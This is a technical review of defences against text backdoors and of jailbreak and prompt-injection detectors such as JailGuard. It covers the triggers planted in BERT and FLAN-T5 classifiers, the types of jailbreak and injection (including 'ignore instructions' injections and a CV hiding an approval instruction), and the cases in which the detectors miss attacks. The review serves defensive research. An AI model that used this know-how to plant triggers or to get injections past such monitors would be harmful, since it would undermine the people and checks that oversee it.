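Defences against backdoors had mostly looked for suspicious words until Qi, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Killer*, tested back-translation. They planted three kinds of trigger in BERT classifiers of short film reviews:

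- a rare, meaningless word such as "cf"
- the sentence "I watched this movie"
- an unusual sentence structure that opens with a subordinate clause

A program added the structural trigger by rewriting the review. For example, it changed "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" to "when you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure".

Qi and colleagues then translated the test reviews into Chinese and back with Google Translate. Trigger success is the share of negative reviews containing the trigger that the classifier calls positive:

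| Trigger | Trigger success, before → after | Clean accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 100% → 49.9% | 90.9% → 84.8% |
| Inserted sentence | 100% → 53.8% | 90.8% → 84.5% |
| Sentence structure | 98.2% → 91.6% | 90.9% → 80.6% |

Back-translation roughly halved the success rate of the first two triggers. The true effect may be somewhat larger, since the success rate also counts negative reviews that the classifier would have got wrong without a trigger. The structural trigger almost always survived, presumably because a sentence that opens with "when" can keep that order when translated into Chinese and back.

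The accuracy of a classifier with no backdoor also fell, from 92.2% to 85.1%. Qi and colleagues judged losses of this size too large for practical use. They also tried rewriting every review in a common sentence structure, which reduced the structural trigger's success to 62.0% but lowered accuracy on clean reviews to 79.3%.

Results were similar for other languages and tasks. In *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems* (2023), back-translation through French cut trigger success on film reviews from 100% to 42.2%, while clean accuracy fell from 95.3% to 85.8%. On the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, trigger success fell further, to 22.5%, and clean accuracy fell less, from 84.3% to 79.2%.

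Subtler backdoors were harder to remove. *Triggerless Backdoor Attack for NLP Tasks with Clean Labels* (2021) describes a backdoor that needs no added trigger. Back-translation lowered its success by only 10 points, compared with 25 points for a backdoor based on word substitutions.

The GPT-4o system did better on the same kinds of trigger. On short film reviews, Jiang and colleagues reduced the success rate of a rare-word trigger from 100% to 12.3% and of a sentence-structure trigger from 87.4% to 43.7%, with no loss of accuracy on clean text. On news items, the sentence-structure trigger's success rate fell from 100% to 3.3%, but accuracy on clean text dropped by four to five points, and a trigger based on poetic style still worked half the time.

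Rare words, fixed phrases and unusual sentence structures are still standard test triggers, and the experiments in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) use all three. *A Survey on Backdoor Attack and Defense in Natural Language Processing* (2022) notes that no single defence had yet dealt with every kind of trigger, and that researchers had applied most defences only to text classification.

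### Synonym replacement against backdoors

*Defending Against Stealthy Backdoor Attacks* (Sagar, Bhatt and Bidaralli, 2022) compared the two operations directly on a BERT classifier that labelled Wikipedia comments as toxic or non-toxic. The classifier had a backdoor that worked only when several ordinary words all appeared in the same comment.

The synonym defence replaced 30% of the words, excluding stop words, with random synonyms from WordNet. A second version chose only synonyms with the same part of speech, so that verbs would replace verbs, for example. The back-translation defence used an open translation system to translate the text into German and back.

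| Defence | Trigger success | Clean accuracy | Time for 5,000 comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.2% | 82.4% | – |
| WordNet synonyms | 27.0% | 80.2% | 18 seconds |
| WordNet synonyms, same part of speech | 22.7% | 81.5% | 25 minutes |
| Back-translation through German | 43.4% | 79.9% | 2 hours 22 minutes |

Synonym replacement was faster and more effective than back-translation, and matching parts of speech helped a little. It worked well against this backdoor because changing any one of the trigger words was enough to stop the attack. Replacing a random 30% of words is more likely to change at least one trigger word when the trigger is longer. For a three-word trigger, the chance would be about 66%. Replacing more words reduced trigger success further, to about 10%, without much loss of accuracy.

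Sagar and colleagues suggest that back-translation did worse because it often left the trigger words in place. In their sample sentence, it only changed "get yourself" to "find yourself". A good translation system may return a short, plain sentence almost unchanged, which is ideal for benign text but leaves a trigger intact.

### Triggers that also respond to synonyms

Synonym replacement works less well if the model has learned to respond to a trigger's meaning. Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024), in *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, planted backdoors in FLAN-T5, a small language model that follows written instructions. They added a phrase to the end of 5% of the positive reviews in its training data, so that the phrase would make the model call a negative review positive. Then they replaced one word of the phrase with a synonym and tested it on short film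 reviews:

| Original trigger | Success | Success with a synonym |
|---|---|---|
| "Give your honest opinion." | 100% | "truthful" 99.7%, "sincere" 99.8%, "candid" 95.6% |
| "tell me seriously" | 99.2% | "earnestly" 97.5%, "sincerely" 90.7%, "solemnly" 16.3% |

"Solemnly" was the exception, with a success rate not far above the roughly 10% that "tell me seriously" produced in a model with no backdoor. The synonyms of "honest" were somewhat less reliable on other kinds of review, and "candid" worked only 67% of the time on restaurant and product reviews.

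Deleting a word from the trigger weakened it more than replacing the word did. "Give your opinion", without "honest", worked on 64.5% of the film reviews and only 17.8% of the restaurant reviews. Raghuram and colleagues think the synonyms work because their embeddings are similar to those of the words they replace. That is a problem for any defence that relies on close synonyms, because the replacements that best preserve a benign text may also preserve the trigger.

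This doesn't contradict Sagar and colleagues' result, because the backdoor in their test was unusually sensitive to exact wording. The attacker had trained the classifier, unlike FLAN-T5, to ignore texts that contained only some of the trigger words.

Some triggers in generative models also survive back-translation, according to *AdvBDGen* (2024), which tested French, Russian and Spanish.

### Why labels survive changes that answers don't

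Both operations and the idea of voting transferred easily to language models. The results for triggers also match the expectation that small changes easily break gibberish suffixes, while fluent role-plays may survive rewording.

The guarantee is harder to transfer to models that generate text. It depends on counting votes for a fixed set of labels, but two good answers to the same prompt rarely match word for word. A defence can count refusals instead, but a guarantee that the model won't refuse doesn't ensure that its answer is right. A synonym table also doesn't cover the meaningless strings in many jailbreaks.

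Clean accuracy is also a poor guide to how much a defence would harm a chatbot's users. In a sample piece of advice from Sagar and colleagues, one synonym version changed "where you want to be" to "where you neediness to be", and the version that matched parts of speech changed it to "where you deprivation to be". Yet they took an accuracy loss of less than three points as assurance that the sentences had kept their meaning.

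Neither version is toxic, so a classifier can still give the right label. If a user asked a chatbot to translate the sentence or correct its grammar, the damage would show in the answer. A classifier with two labels gives a huge number of different texts the same label, and its accuracy isn't affected by changes to a text that leave its label the same.

A language model can sometimes answer a damaged prompt correctly, but the harm can be large when the answer depends on exact details. In Yung and colleagues' test, GPT-4's score on school maths problems fell by about 16 percentage points after back-translation, while the score of Qi and colleagues' classifier without a backdoor fell by seven on film reviews. The comparison is rough because the maths problems went through three languages and the film reviews through one. Both teams used Google Translate, and Yung and colleagues warn that another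 translation system could give different results.

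## How does a detector turn reworded prompts into a verdict?

JailGuard flags a prompt when the protected model's answers to its variants differ too much from one another. The method needs only the text of the answers, so it works even when a developer keeps the model's inner workings private. Its main drawback is that the model has to answer eight extra prompts for each one it receives.

### From variants to a number

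JailGuard first makes *N* variants of the prompt, eight by default. Zhang and colleagues tested each kind of change separately, then used an optimiser to search for the best mixture. In the default mixture, each variant has a 52% chance of targeted insertion, a 24% chance of extra punctuation and a 24% chance of back-translation. Targeted insertion scatters a meaningless placeholder through the text, most densely in the sentences whose words recur most often. On average, about two of the eight variants are back-translations, and roughly one prompt in nine has none. Synonym replacement isn't in the mixture, but JailGuard can use it, or any other single kind of change, for all the variants.

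The protected model then answers every variant. To turn an answer into a vector, JailGuard looks up a list of numbers for each word in spaCy, an open-source language library, and takes the average. For answers *i* and *j*, with vectors *V*ᵢ and *V*ⱼ, it calculates the cosine similarity:

*S*ᵢⱼ = cos(*V*ᵢ, *V*ⱼ)

These values fill a table with *N* rows and *N* columns. Row *i* holds the similarity of answer *i* to every answer, including itself. The program divides each row by its total:

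*Q*ᵢ(*k*) = *S*ᵢₖ / Σₘ *S*ᵢₘ

Here *k* is the column, and the sum runs over all *N* columns. Each row now adds up to one, like a probability distribution, although its entries aren't the probabilities of anything. The program can therefore compare two rows using Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

*D*ᵢⱼ = Σₖ *Q*ᵢ(*k*) × ln(*Q*ᵢ(*k*) / *Q*ⱼ(*k*))

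The result is zero if the rows are identical and grows as they move apart. It also depends on the order of the two rows, so *D*ᵢⱼ and *D*ⱼᵢ usually differ a little, and JailGuard checks both. It flags the prompt if

*D*ᵢⱼ ≥ θ for any *i* and *j*

where θ is the threshold, 0.02 for text. The largest *D*ᵢⱼ is the response divergence, and it alone decides whether this test flags the prompt.

### An example with three answers

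Take the recruiter's CV again, with its hidden instruction to approve the candidate. To keep the arithmetic short, let JailGuard make only three variants. The instruction survives in two of them, and the model approves the candidate in similar words both times. In the third, the rewording breaks the instruction, and the model writes a proper assessment. The first two answers have a similarity of 0.95, and the third has a similarity of 0.60 to each of them:

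| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Row after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.392, 0.373, 0.235 |
| Answer 2 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.373, 0.392, 0.235 |
| Answer 3 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.273, 0.273, 0.455 |

The divergence of row 1 from row 3 is

*D*₁₃ = 0.392 × ln(0.392 / 0.273) + 0.373 × ln(0.373 / 0.273) + 0.235 × ln(0.235 / 0.455) ≈ 0.104

In the other direction, *D*₃₁ is about 0.115. Both values are more than five times the threshold, so JailGuard flags the prompt. The divergence between the first two answers is only about 0.001.

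If the third answer's similarity to the others is 0.80 instead of 0.60, *D*₁₃ falls to about 0.0195, just under the threshold of 0.02. But *D*₃₁ is about 0.0204, so JailGuard still flags the prompt. At a similarity of 0.81, both values are below the threshold and the prompt passes.

With eight answers, a single odd one has less effect because it fills only one column in eight. If the other seven have a similarity of 0.95 to one another, an odd answer with a similarity of 0.60 to them gives a largest divergence of about 0.060, and JailGuard still flags the prompt. At a similarity of 0.80, the largest divergence is only about 0.010, and the prompt passes. The odd answer's similarity has to fall to roughly 0.73 before JailGuard flags the prompt.

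Real attacks can score much higher. Zhang and colleagues report a divergence of 1.12 for an injection that made a spam filter pass a lottery scam, and 0.22 for a jailbreak. A benign request for the code of a "fake chatbot" window scored between 0.002 and 0.013. Some other detectors wrongly blocked that request because of the word "fake".

The choice of word vectors makes little difference to accuracy, the share of all prompts classified correctly. When Zhang and colleagues tried a larger spaCy model and BERT on 1,000 prompts, average accuracy stayed between 80.2% and 81.9%. Replacing the Kullback-Leibler divergence with the mean squared difference between the rows before rescaling made the calculation simpler but lowered accuracy from 80.4% to 78.2%. Attacks and benign prompts had closer scores on this measure, so the results depended more on the exact threshold.

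### When all the answers agree

JailGuard compares the answers to the reworded prompts with one another, never with the answer to the original prompt. This causes a problem when rewording breaks a jailbreak in all eight variants, because the model then refuses eight times in much the same words and the divergence is close to zero.

Zhang and colleagues therefore added a rule that JailGuard flags a prompt if every answer contains a refusal phrase, regardless of the divergence. The rule also flags a benign prompt if the model refuses every version of it, but the user would probably have received a refusal anyway.

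JailGuard has no equivalent rule for prompt injections. If the rewording breaks the hidden instruction in all eight variants of the CV, the model writes eight proper assessments. These agree, so JailGuard lets the prompt through. The model then answers the original prompt, in which the instruction still works.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Let *r* be the probability that a variant breaks the attack, independently of the others. Assume that the answers diverge enough only when some variants break the attack and others don't. The chance of detection is then

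- 1 − (1 − *r*)⁸ for a jailbreak, since eight refusals also count
- 1 − *r*⁸ − (1 − *r*)⁸ for a prompt injection

If *r* is 0.5, JailGuard detects both jailbreaks and injections more than 99% of the time. If *r* is 0.9, it detects almost every jailbreak but only 57% of injections.

Azov, Rivlin and Shtar (2026) found a large gap of this kind in *SALLIE*, where they ran JailGuard with its original threshold on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model from 2025. JailGuard missed 12% of text jailbreaks and 80% of text injections. Agreement among the answers may explain part of the difference, but so may the threshold, which Zhang and colleagues had chosen for GPT-3.5. The injections also came from an existing dataset, and if Gemini ignored some of them from the start, the variants had no working attack to disrupt and those misses did no harm.

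### One odd answer is enough

JailGuard can flag a prompt because of a single unusual answer, which a majority vote would ignore. Zhang and colleagues describe a role-play jailbreak that SmoothLLM missed because only one of the prompt's eight altered copies led to a refusal. Under JailGuard's rule, one refusal among seven harmful answers would normally be enough to flag the prompt, because a refusal differs so much from the rest.

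The same sensitivity makes false alarms more likely. Suppose rewording gives each variant of a benign prompt a 5% chance of producing an answer unusual enough to cross the threshold. With eight independent variants, the chance that at least one answer crosses it and causes a false alarm is 34%.

A correct answer can still be unusual, because the vectors reflect its wording. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a question about whether Antarctica is at the North or South Pole. More than 70% of the variants produced the same short sentence saying it is at the South Pole. When the researchers generated more variants, some answers instead explained what the words "Arctic" and "Antarctica" refer to. The divergence reached 0.11, about the same as in the CV example, although the question was benign.

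The number doesn't show why the answers differ. The rewording may have broken an attack or damaged a benign prompt. The model may also have phrased the same facts differently, which can happen even with identical prompts because chatbots usually choose their words partly at random.

A similarity score can also miss important differences between answers, as it can between prompts. An average of word vectors does not depend on word order, so "The landlord owes the tenant money" and "The tenant owes the landlord money" have the same vector. An injection that changes one detail of a long answer could therefore go undetected, even if some of the reworded prompts stop it from working.

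### Counting refusals instead

SmoothLLM and similar defences look for refusals. *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (Candogan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains that they treat an answer as a refusal if it contains a typical phrase such as "Sorry" or "I cannot". This check is quick and easy to interpret, and it ignores harmless changes of wording. But it would mistake a letter beginning "Sorry to trouble you again" for a refusal, and it would miss a refusal that uses none of these phrases.

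Zhang and colleagues compared the two approaches on 2,000 jailbreaks, 2,000 prompt injections and 6,000 benign prompts, using GPT-3.5. They kept JailGuard's variants but replaced the divergence test with a count of refusal phrases. They also did the reverse, applying the divergence test to copies made by SmoothLLM's "swap" method, which overwrites random characters. The false positive rates below follow from the precision and recall they report:

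| Variants | Test applied to the answers | Recall | False positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailGuard's mixture | Divergence | 86.1% | 13.8% | 86.14% |
| JailGuard's mixture | Vote on refusal phrases | 41.8% | 4.8% | 73.82% |
| JailGuard's mixture | Refusal phrases in one random answer | 40.5% | 5.9% | 72.64% |
| SmoothLLM's swaps | Divergence | 84.5% | 35.8% | 72.32% |
| SmoothLLM's swaps | Vote on refusal phrases | 45.0% | 6.1% | 74.33% |

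Measuring divergence instead of counting refusals doubled the share of attacks that JailGuard caught, but nearly tripled the false alarms. Most of the gain probably came from prompt injections, which made up half the attacks and seldom lead to refusals. If every attack caught by the refusal vote was a jailbreak, the vote caught about 84% of the jailbreaks. Counting refusals might therefore catch nearly as many attacks on a chatbot that reads no outside material and so faces few injections.

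The divergence test also depends on variants that keep the answers to benign prompts stable. With SmoothLLM's swaps, it flagged more than a third of benign prompts and was less accurate than the refusal vote.

These figures may overstate how well JailGuard works, because Zhang and colleagues chose the threshold and the mixture of changes using 70% of the dataset, then reported results on all of it. This overlap is unlikely to explain a doubling of recall, but JailGuard could do worse on new kinds of attack.

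The accuracy of refusal counting also depends on the model. Candogan and colleagues found that SmoothLLM's swap version flagged 58% of ordinary instructions on Llama 2, which refuses readily. On GPT-4o mini, it flagged under 1% of ordinary instructions but caught only 11% of GCG attacks.

### What eight answers cost

JailGuard has the model answer eight variants of a prompt before it answers the prompt itself, so a benign prompt needs nine answers in total. On GPT-3.5, Zhang and colleagues measured an average of 450 tokens and one to two seconds per variant. The eight variants together use 3,600 to 4,000 tokens, which cost about one US cent at the prices of the time.

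A developer who controls the model can generate the eight answers in parallel, so the check takes little longer than a single answer, but this takes more memory. In a simulation on MiniGPT-4, an open model that accepts images and text, eight variants needed 3.95 GB, a quarter of what the model used. The delay can be much longer for a developer who doesn't control the model. Azov and colleagues measured a median delay of 12.9 seconds per prompt on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

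Having a cheaper model answer the variants is risky. Zhang and colleagues warn that a much weaker model may give erratic answers to complex prompts, which would cause false alarms. A model without safety training may not refuse anything. In a test on 100 attack prompts, the stronger GPT-4o raised detection by 2% to 13%, depending on the perturbation, but cost more than twice as much per token. Zhang and colleagues recommend having the protected model itself answer the variants. Making fewer variants also saves money but lowers recall somewhat.

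### Detectors that need only one pass

Other detectors avoid the extra answers by using information that the text of an answer doesn't contain, such as the probabilities a language model assigns to each possible next token. These can differ between attacks and benign prompts. Candogan and colleagues found that the first token of an answer usually has one or two strong candidates when the prompt is benign, but more when it is a jailbreak.

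Their detector uses the 50 highest probabilities at each of the first five positions and passes them to a small classifier. On Llama 2 it took 0.23 seconds per prompt, compared with 19 to 20 seconds for SmoothLLM with ten copies. It caught over 99% of the attacks and flagged at most 0.25% of benign prompts, but on Vicuna it flagged about 12% of them. The classifier needs access to the probabilities and examples of successful attacks to train on. For OpenAI's models, only the five most likely tokens at each position were available. With these, the detector caught 85% of attacks on GPT-4 and flagged 9.5% of benign prompts, in a test with only 40 attacks.

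Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!*, use only the probability of the most likely first token in the model's answer, and flag the prompt if that probability is too low. The check happens while the model produces its normal answer, so it adds almost no computation. However, the raw probability can be misleading. Vicuna-13B was more confident when responding to jailbreaks from AutoDAN, a program that evolves fluent attack prompts, than when responding to benign prompts.

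Chen and colleagues corrected this by adding a short instruction such as "You are a good Assistant." to the start of each prompt and rescaling the probabilities to reduce overconfidence. The score for AutoDAN rose from 0.05 to 0.94, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect.

A detector can also reach a verdict before the model writes anything. Azov and colleagues built one that reads the model's internal numbers at the last token of the prompt and finds the stored examples with the most similar numbers. It flags the prompt if enough of those examples are attacks. With Gemma 3, a small open model from Google, it missed 20% of text jailbreaks and 25% of text injections, and wrongly flagged 6% of benign texts. JailGuard wrongly flagged 8% of the same texts. Checking a 1,000-token prompt took about 0.2 seconds, though on different hardware from the JailGuard test. The method requires access to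 the model's internals, which companies don't usually give to outside users.

A separate classifier needs no access to the protected model. *GuardNet* (2026) describes a group of small neural networks that label a prompt in about 50 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, roughly 400 times faster than language models acting as judges on the same hardware. The networks can't generate text, so they are less exposed to instructions hidden in the prompt. They scored lower than the better judges, Mistral-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on F1, which combines precision and recall.

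## How many attacks and how many benign prompts does each perturbation flag?

In the main test of JailGuard, synonym replacement caught 79.3% of attack prompts and wrongly flagged 27.5% of benign ones. Back-translation caught 83.4% of attacks and wrongly flagged 20.7% of benign prompts. Some simpler edits, which only scatter a meaningless placeholder through the text, caught about as many attacks with fewer false alarms.

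Zhang and colleagues published these results in 2025 but tested GPT-3.5-Turbo-1106, a model from November 2023. Later tests on newer models found JailGuard less accurate, but they evaluated it only as a whole.

### The prompts in the test

Zhang and colleagues used 4,000 attack prompts and 6,000 benign ones, and made eight variants of each. Half the attacks were jailbreaks of seven types, and half were prompt injections of five types. The benign prompts came from public collections of instructions for chatbots and included general-knowledge questions, role-play and logic problems.

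All the attacks had already worked on GPT-3.5-Turbo-1106. The researchers scored each jailbreak from 1 to 5 for how fully the model's answer broke OpenAI's rules, and kept only those that scored 5. Two researchers then checked the remaining prompts by hand. They agreed almost perfectly, with a score of 0.97 on a scale where 1 is full agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. For the injections, they used an existing program to confirm that each one diverted the model.

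This selection left few prompts from some attack methods. DeepInception, which hides a harmful request inside nested stories, produced 300 prompts, but only two worked.

Selecting attacks this way may make them look more fragile than they are. Chatbot output is partly random, so a jailbreak that works only some of the time can pass the check by luck, and the model's answers to it would then vary even without rewording. Zhang and colleagues give no results for eight unaltered copies of each prompt, so it's hard to tell how much of the divergence, or how many of the false alarms, came from rewording.

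### Results for each perturbation

The table covers all eight perturbations and JailGuard's default mixture of three of them. The random edits insert a placeholder, replace characters with it or delete characters. The targeted edits make the same changes, mainly in sentences whose words recur often.

| Perturbation | Recall | Precision | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punctuation insertion | 65.70% | 84.34% | 8.13% |
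| Random insertion | 70.18% | 80.59% | 11.27% |
| Targeted insertion | 79.15% | 82.04% | 11.55% |
| Random deletion | 75.35% | 79.57% | 12.90% |
| Default mixture | 86.10% | 80.58% | 13.83% |
| Random replacement | 78.23% | 75.16% | 17.23% |
| Targeted replacement | 84.23% | 74.27% | 19.45% |
| Back-translation | 83.43% | 72.84% | 20.73% |
| Synonym replacement | 79.30% | 65.77% | 27.52% |

Zhang and colleagues print the share of benign prompts that each method let through, and the false positive rate is the remainder. It can also be derived from recall and precision:

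false positive rate = recall × (1 − precision) / precision × (attack prompts / benign prompts)

For synonym replacement, this gives 0.793 × 0.3423 / 0.6577 × (4,000 / 6,000), or about 27.5%, which matches the printed figure.

Synonym replacement and targeted insertion caught almost the same number of attacks (3,172 and 3,166), but synonym replacement wrongly flagged 1,651 benign prompts, while targeted insertion wrongly flagged 693.

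Raising the threshold for synonym replacement would reduce its false alarms but also lower its recall below that of targeted insertion, so the method would still be at a disadvantage. The two methods could compare differently at a much higher or lower recall.

Back-translation caught 165 more attacks than synonym replacement and raised about 400 fewer false alarms. It still did slightly worse than targeted replacement on both measures, and clearly worse than the default mixture. The comparison favors the mixture because the researchers tuned it on much of the same data. About a quarter of the mixture's variants are back-translations, so back-translation may be more useful combined with other edits than alone.

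Synonym replacement did less well when Zhang and colleagues combined it with random insertion and random deletion. Recall was 83.9%, and the reported precision implies a false positive rate of about 24%, roughly twice that of random insertion or random deletion alone.

The precision figures are much higher than a developer could expect in practice, because 40% of the prompts in the test were attacks. Take the earlier example of 1,000 prompts a day, of which 20 are attacks. At the rates in the table, the results would be:

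| Perturbation | Attacks caught | Benign prompts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted insertion | 16 | 113 | 12% |
| Default mixture | 17 | 136 | 11% |
| Back-translation | 17 | 203 | 8% |
| Synonym replacement | 16 | 270 | 6% |

Even with the default mixture, almost nine out of ten flagged prompts would be benign. With synonym replacement, the system would block more than a quarter of all benign prompts to catch 16 attacks.

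### Results by type of attack

Back-translation worked best on long jailbreaks, while synonym replacement was unusually good at catching one kind of machine-written jailbreak. The jailbreaks in the test included:

- **Templates:** prompts that people wrote by hand, based on more than 50 patterns.
- **Jailbroken:** prompts that exploit known weaknesses in safety training, for example by leaving out the vowels in a harmful request.
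- **TAP:** prompts that a language model wrote and refined, exploring several lines of revision at once.
- **PAIR:** prompts from the similar method described earlier.
- **GPTFuzz:** random alterations of templates written by people.

The simplest injections, which Zhang and colleagues call naive, just add an instruction to the text. Others first give a fake answer to the user's task, tell the model to ignore its earlier instructions, or use special characters such as line breaks to set the new instruction apart. The combined attack uses several of these tricks together.

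The next table gives recall for each type. The prompt counts and totals are derived from the percentages that Zhang and colleagues report. The jailbreak total includes 11 prompts from two small groups without their own rows.

| Attack | Prompts | Synonym replacement | Back-translation | Punctuation insertion | Targeted insertion | Default mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 939 | 79.2% | 90.3% | 55.3% | 84.9% | 90.7% |
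| Jailbroken | 672 | 79.2% | 88.8% | 60.9% | 78.1% | 86.2% |
| TAP | 253 | 96.8% | 71.1% | 56.5% | 77.1% | 82.6% |
| PAIR | 94 | 77.7% | 78.7% | 64.9% | 78.7% | 83.0% |
| GPTFuzz | 31 | 74.2% | 67.7% | 41.9% | 100% | 90.3% |
| **All jailbreaks** | 2,000 | 81.4% | 86.2% | 57.5% | 81.5% | 87.6% |
| Combined injection | 717 | 92.1% | 95.5% | 95.1% | 97.1% | 99.3% |
| Fake answer | 419 | 74.7% | 77.8% | 65.2% | 69.2% | 78.3% |
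| Special characters | 317 | 66.2% | 78.9% | 60.3% | 65.0% | 70.0% |
| Ignore instructions | 291 | 69.4% | 68.7% | 74.9% | 74.6% | 80.4% |
| Naive injection | 256 | 62.1% | 59.8% | 44.5% | 50.0% | 76.6% |
| **All injections** | 2,000 | 77.2% | 80.7% | 73.9% | 76.9% | 84.6% |

Synonym replacement caught 96.84% of TAP prompts, missing eight. The next best method, targeted replacement, caught 84.19%. Zhang and colleagues don't explain the difference. Some of these detections may have little to do with breaking an attack, since synonym replacement also made the answers diverge for more than a quarter of benign prompts. TAP prompts are often fluent requests that resemble benign ones, so changing their words could alter the answers in the same way.

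Back-translation caught 90.31% of the template jailbreaks and 88.84% of the Jailbroken prompts, more than any other single perturbation. This supports the researchers' expectation that rewriting a whole template would disrupt it. It also shows that fluent role-plays sometimes stop working when reworded, at least on GPT-3.5.

Zhang and colleagues contradict themselves about how well synonym replacement works on templates. In one passage they call it ineffective and notably worse than most other methods, but in another they group it with back-translation as a strong method for long jailbreaks. It ranked fifth of the nine methods in their results. At 79.2%, it did better than all four random character edits, which ranged from 55.3% to 73.2%, but worse than back-translation, both targeted edits and the mixture.

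Synonym replacement's advantage over small edits was almost entirely in catching jailbreaks. It caught 24 percentage points more jailbreaks than punctuation insertion, but only three points more injections. Random deletion and synonym replacement each caught 1,544 injections, but random deletion raised less than half as many false alarms.

A defence against jailbreaks alone can also count refusals, as SmoothLLM does. Its swap method caught 1,628 jailbreaks, the same number as synonym replacement with JailGuard's divergence test, but flagged only 6.1% of benign prompts. It caught only 171 of the 2,000 injections. A chatbot that reads no outside material isn't exposed to such injections, so it would have gained nothing in this test from using synonym replacement instead of the swap method. Back-translation caught about 95 more jailbreaks than SmoothLLM, but raised more than three times as many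 false alarms.

The researchers also had GPT-3.5 paraphrase each prompt once and then answer the paraphrase. Treating a refusal as a sign of an attack, they flagged about 60% of jailbreaks and 5% of injections, along with 7.5% of benign prompts. The 5% figure understates how well paraphrasing protects against injections, because a failed injection doesn't produce a refusal.

### Tests on newer models

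The separate rates for synonym replacement and back-translation come from tests on GPT-3.5. Zhang and colleagues' small test on GPT-4o included no benign prompts, so it did not measure a false positive rate.

Hua, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring*, tested JailGuard's default mixtures on two open models that accept both images and text. The prompts were a mix of text alone and text with images. The table compares these results with the original one on GPT-3.5 and with the text results of Azov and colleagues on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite:

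| Model | Input | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Text | 86.1% | 13.8% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-Vicuna-7B | Text and images | 86.0% | 35.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Text and images | 64.1% | 51.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Text | 88% of jailbreaks, 20% of injections | 8% |

On Qwen, JailGuard did little better than guessing. Changing the threshold would not have helped much, because JailGuard's divergence scores were slightly worse than chance at separating attacks from benign inputs.

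Part of this failure is unrelated to rewording text. Hua and colleagues found that many false alarms came from rotating images, which changed the model's answers to questions about them. For some attacks, the model refused nearly every variant. JailGuard missed these attacks because the answers agreed, although the model was already safe. They also describe a version of JailGuard that uses divergence alone, without the rule that eight refusals count as an attack, and warn that their settings may not have been the best.

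The Gemini test is closer to the original because its results for text are reported separately. The false positive rate depended strongly on the kind of prompt. Azov and colleagues used 200 benign prompts from each of three sources. JailGuard flagged 1% of the prompts based on hotel reviews, 9% of the yes-or-no questions and 14% of the general instructions. The general instructions are the most similar to Zhang and colleagues' benign prompts, and their rate is almost the same as the 13.8% on GPT-3.5.

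Recall is harder to compare. JailGuard missed between 71% and 93% of injections, depending on the source, but some of those injections may never have worked on Gemini. Its 88% recall on jailbreaks may include prompts that posed no danger, because the rule for eight refusals flags any harmful request that Gemini refuses in every version. The 88% recall therefore doesn't show that rewording broke 88% of working jailbreaks.

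Azov and colleagues also asked Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite directly whether each prompt contained an attack. It missed 4% of jailbreaks and 8% of injections, and flagged none of the 600 benign texts. GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, missed 7% of jailbreaks and 1% of injections, and also flagged no benign texts. When Zhang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 as a judge in their own test, it caught 87.8% of attacks but wrongly flagged 37.6% of benign prompts.

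The two tests used different prompts, so they don't show exactly how much judges have improved. The comparison with JailGuard isn't quite fair either, because a judge can flag an attack that wouldn't have worked, whereas divergence mostly reveals attacks that succeed on some variants and fail on others. But a judge needs only one short answer per prompt instead of JailGuard's eight full ones, and it made far fewer mistakes on these texts.

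## Why are benign prompts flagged?

JailGuard flags a benign prompt when the answers to its variants differ too much, or when the model refuses every variant. This can happen because the rewording changes the request's meaning or makes it look harmful, because the request has many good answers, or because the model is unsure of the answer. Zhang and colleagues attribute the extra false alarms from synonym replacement and back-translation to changed meaning. Their results fit that explanation but don't rule out the others.

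### Four causes of a false alarm

One of Zhang and colleagues' benign prompts asks for a list of red wines that go with ribeye steak, using "a./b./c. as bullets". JailGuard did not flag it, but a synonym swap could easily change its meaning. WordNet lists "slug" as a synonym for the kind of "bullet" fired from a gun. If a variant says "Use a./b./c. as slugs", the model may drop the lettering or ask what the user means. The answers would then differ because the swap changed the request, even if each answer suited its prompt.

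Other prompts produce different answers even when they aren't reworded. Zhang and colleagues give the example "Suggest some names for a friendly group in telegram", which gets a new set of names each time. They call such prompts heuristic instructions and describe them as the main cause of JailGuard's false alarms. Requests like this are common. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) sorted about 35,000 short queries people had sent to GPT-4 and found that three quarters allowed more than one good answer.

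A question with one right answer can also be flagged if the model doesn't know the answer and guesses differently each time. Hua and colleagues give an example from Qwen2.5-VL-7B in *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring*. A user asked the model to read a blurred CAPTCHA, the distorted text that websites use to keep out automated programs. The model read it as "takrth 1863", "lartc 1863" and "anrth 1863" on three attempts, and JailGuard flagged the request. Hua and colleagues attribute the model's instability to blurred text, but JailGuard also blurs and rotates images to make its variants, which probably made the text harder to read.

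When a model is unsure of its answer to a benign question, rewording the question can change the answer. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) tested models on reworded yes-or-no questions. Stronger models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, gave the same answer nearly every time, while weaker ones, such as Llama 3.1, came closer to an even split between yes and no. A detector that looks for such changes is therefore likely to raise more false alarms when it protects a weaker model.

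Finally, a correct synonym can make a harmless request look dangerous. WordNet lists "shoot" as a synonym for "photograph", so "How do I photograph a bride at dusk?" can become "How do I shoot a bride at dusk?" This causes a false alarm if the model refuses only some of the variants, because the answers diverge, or if it refuses all of them, because JailGuard's rule for eight refusals applies.

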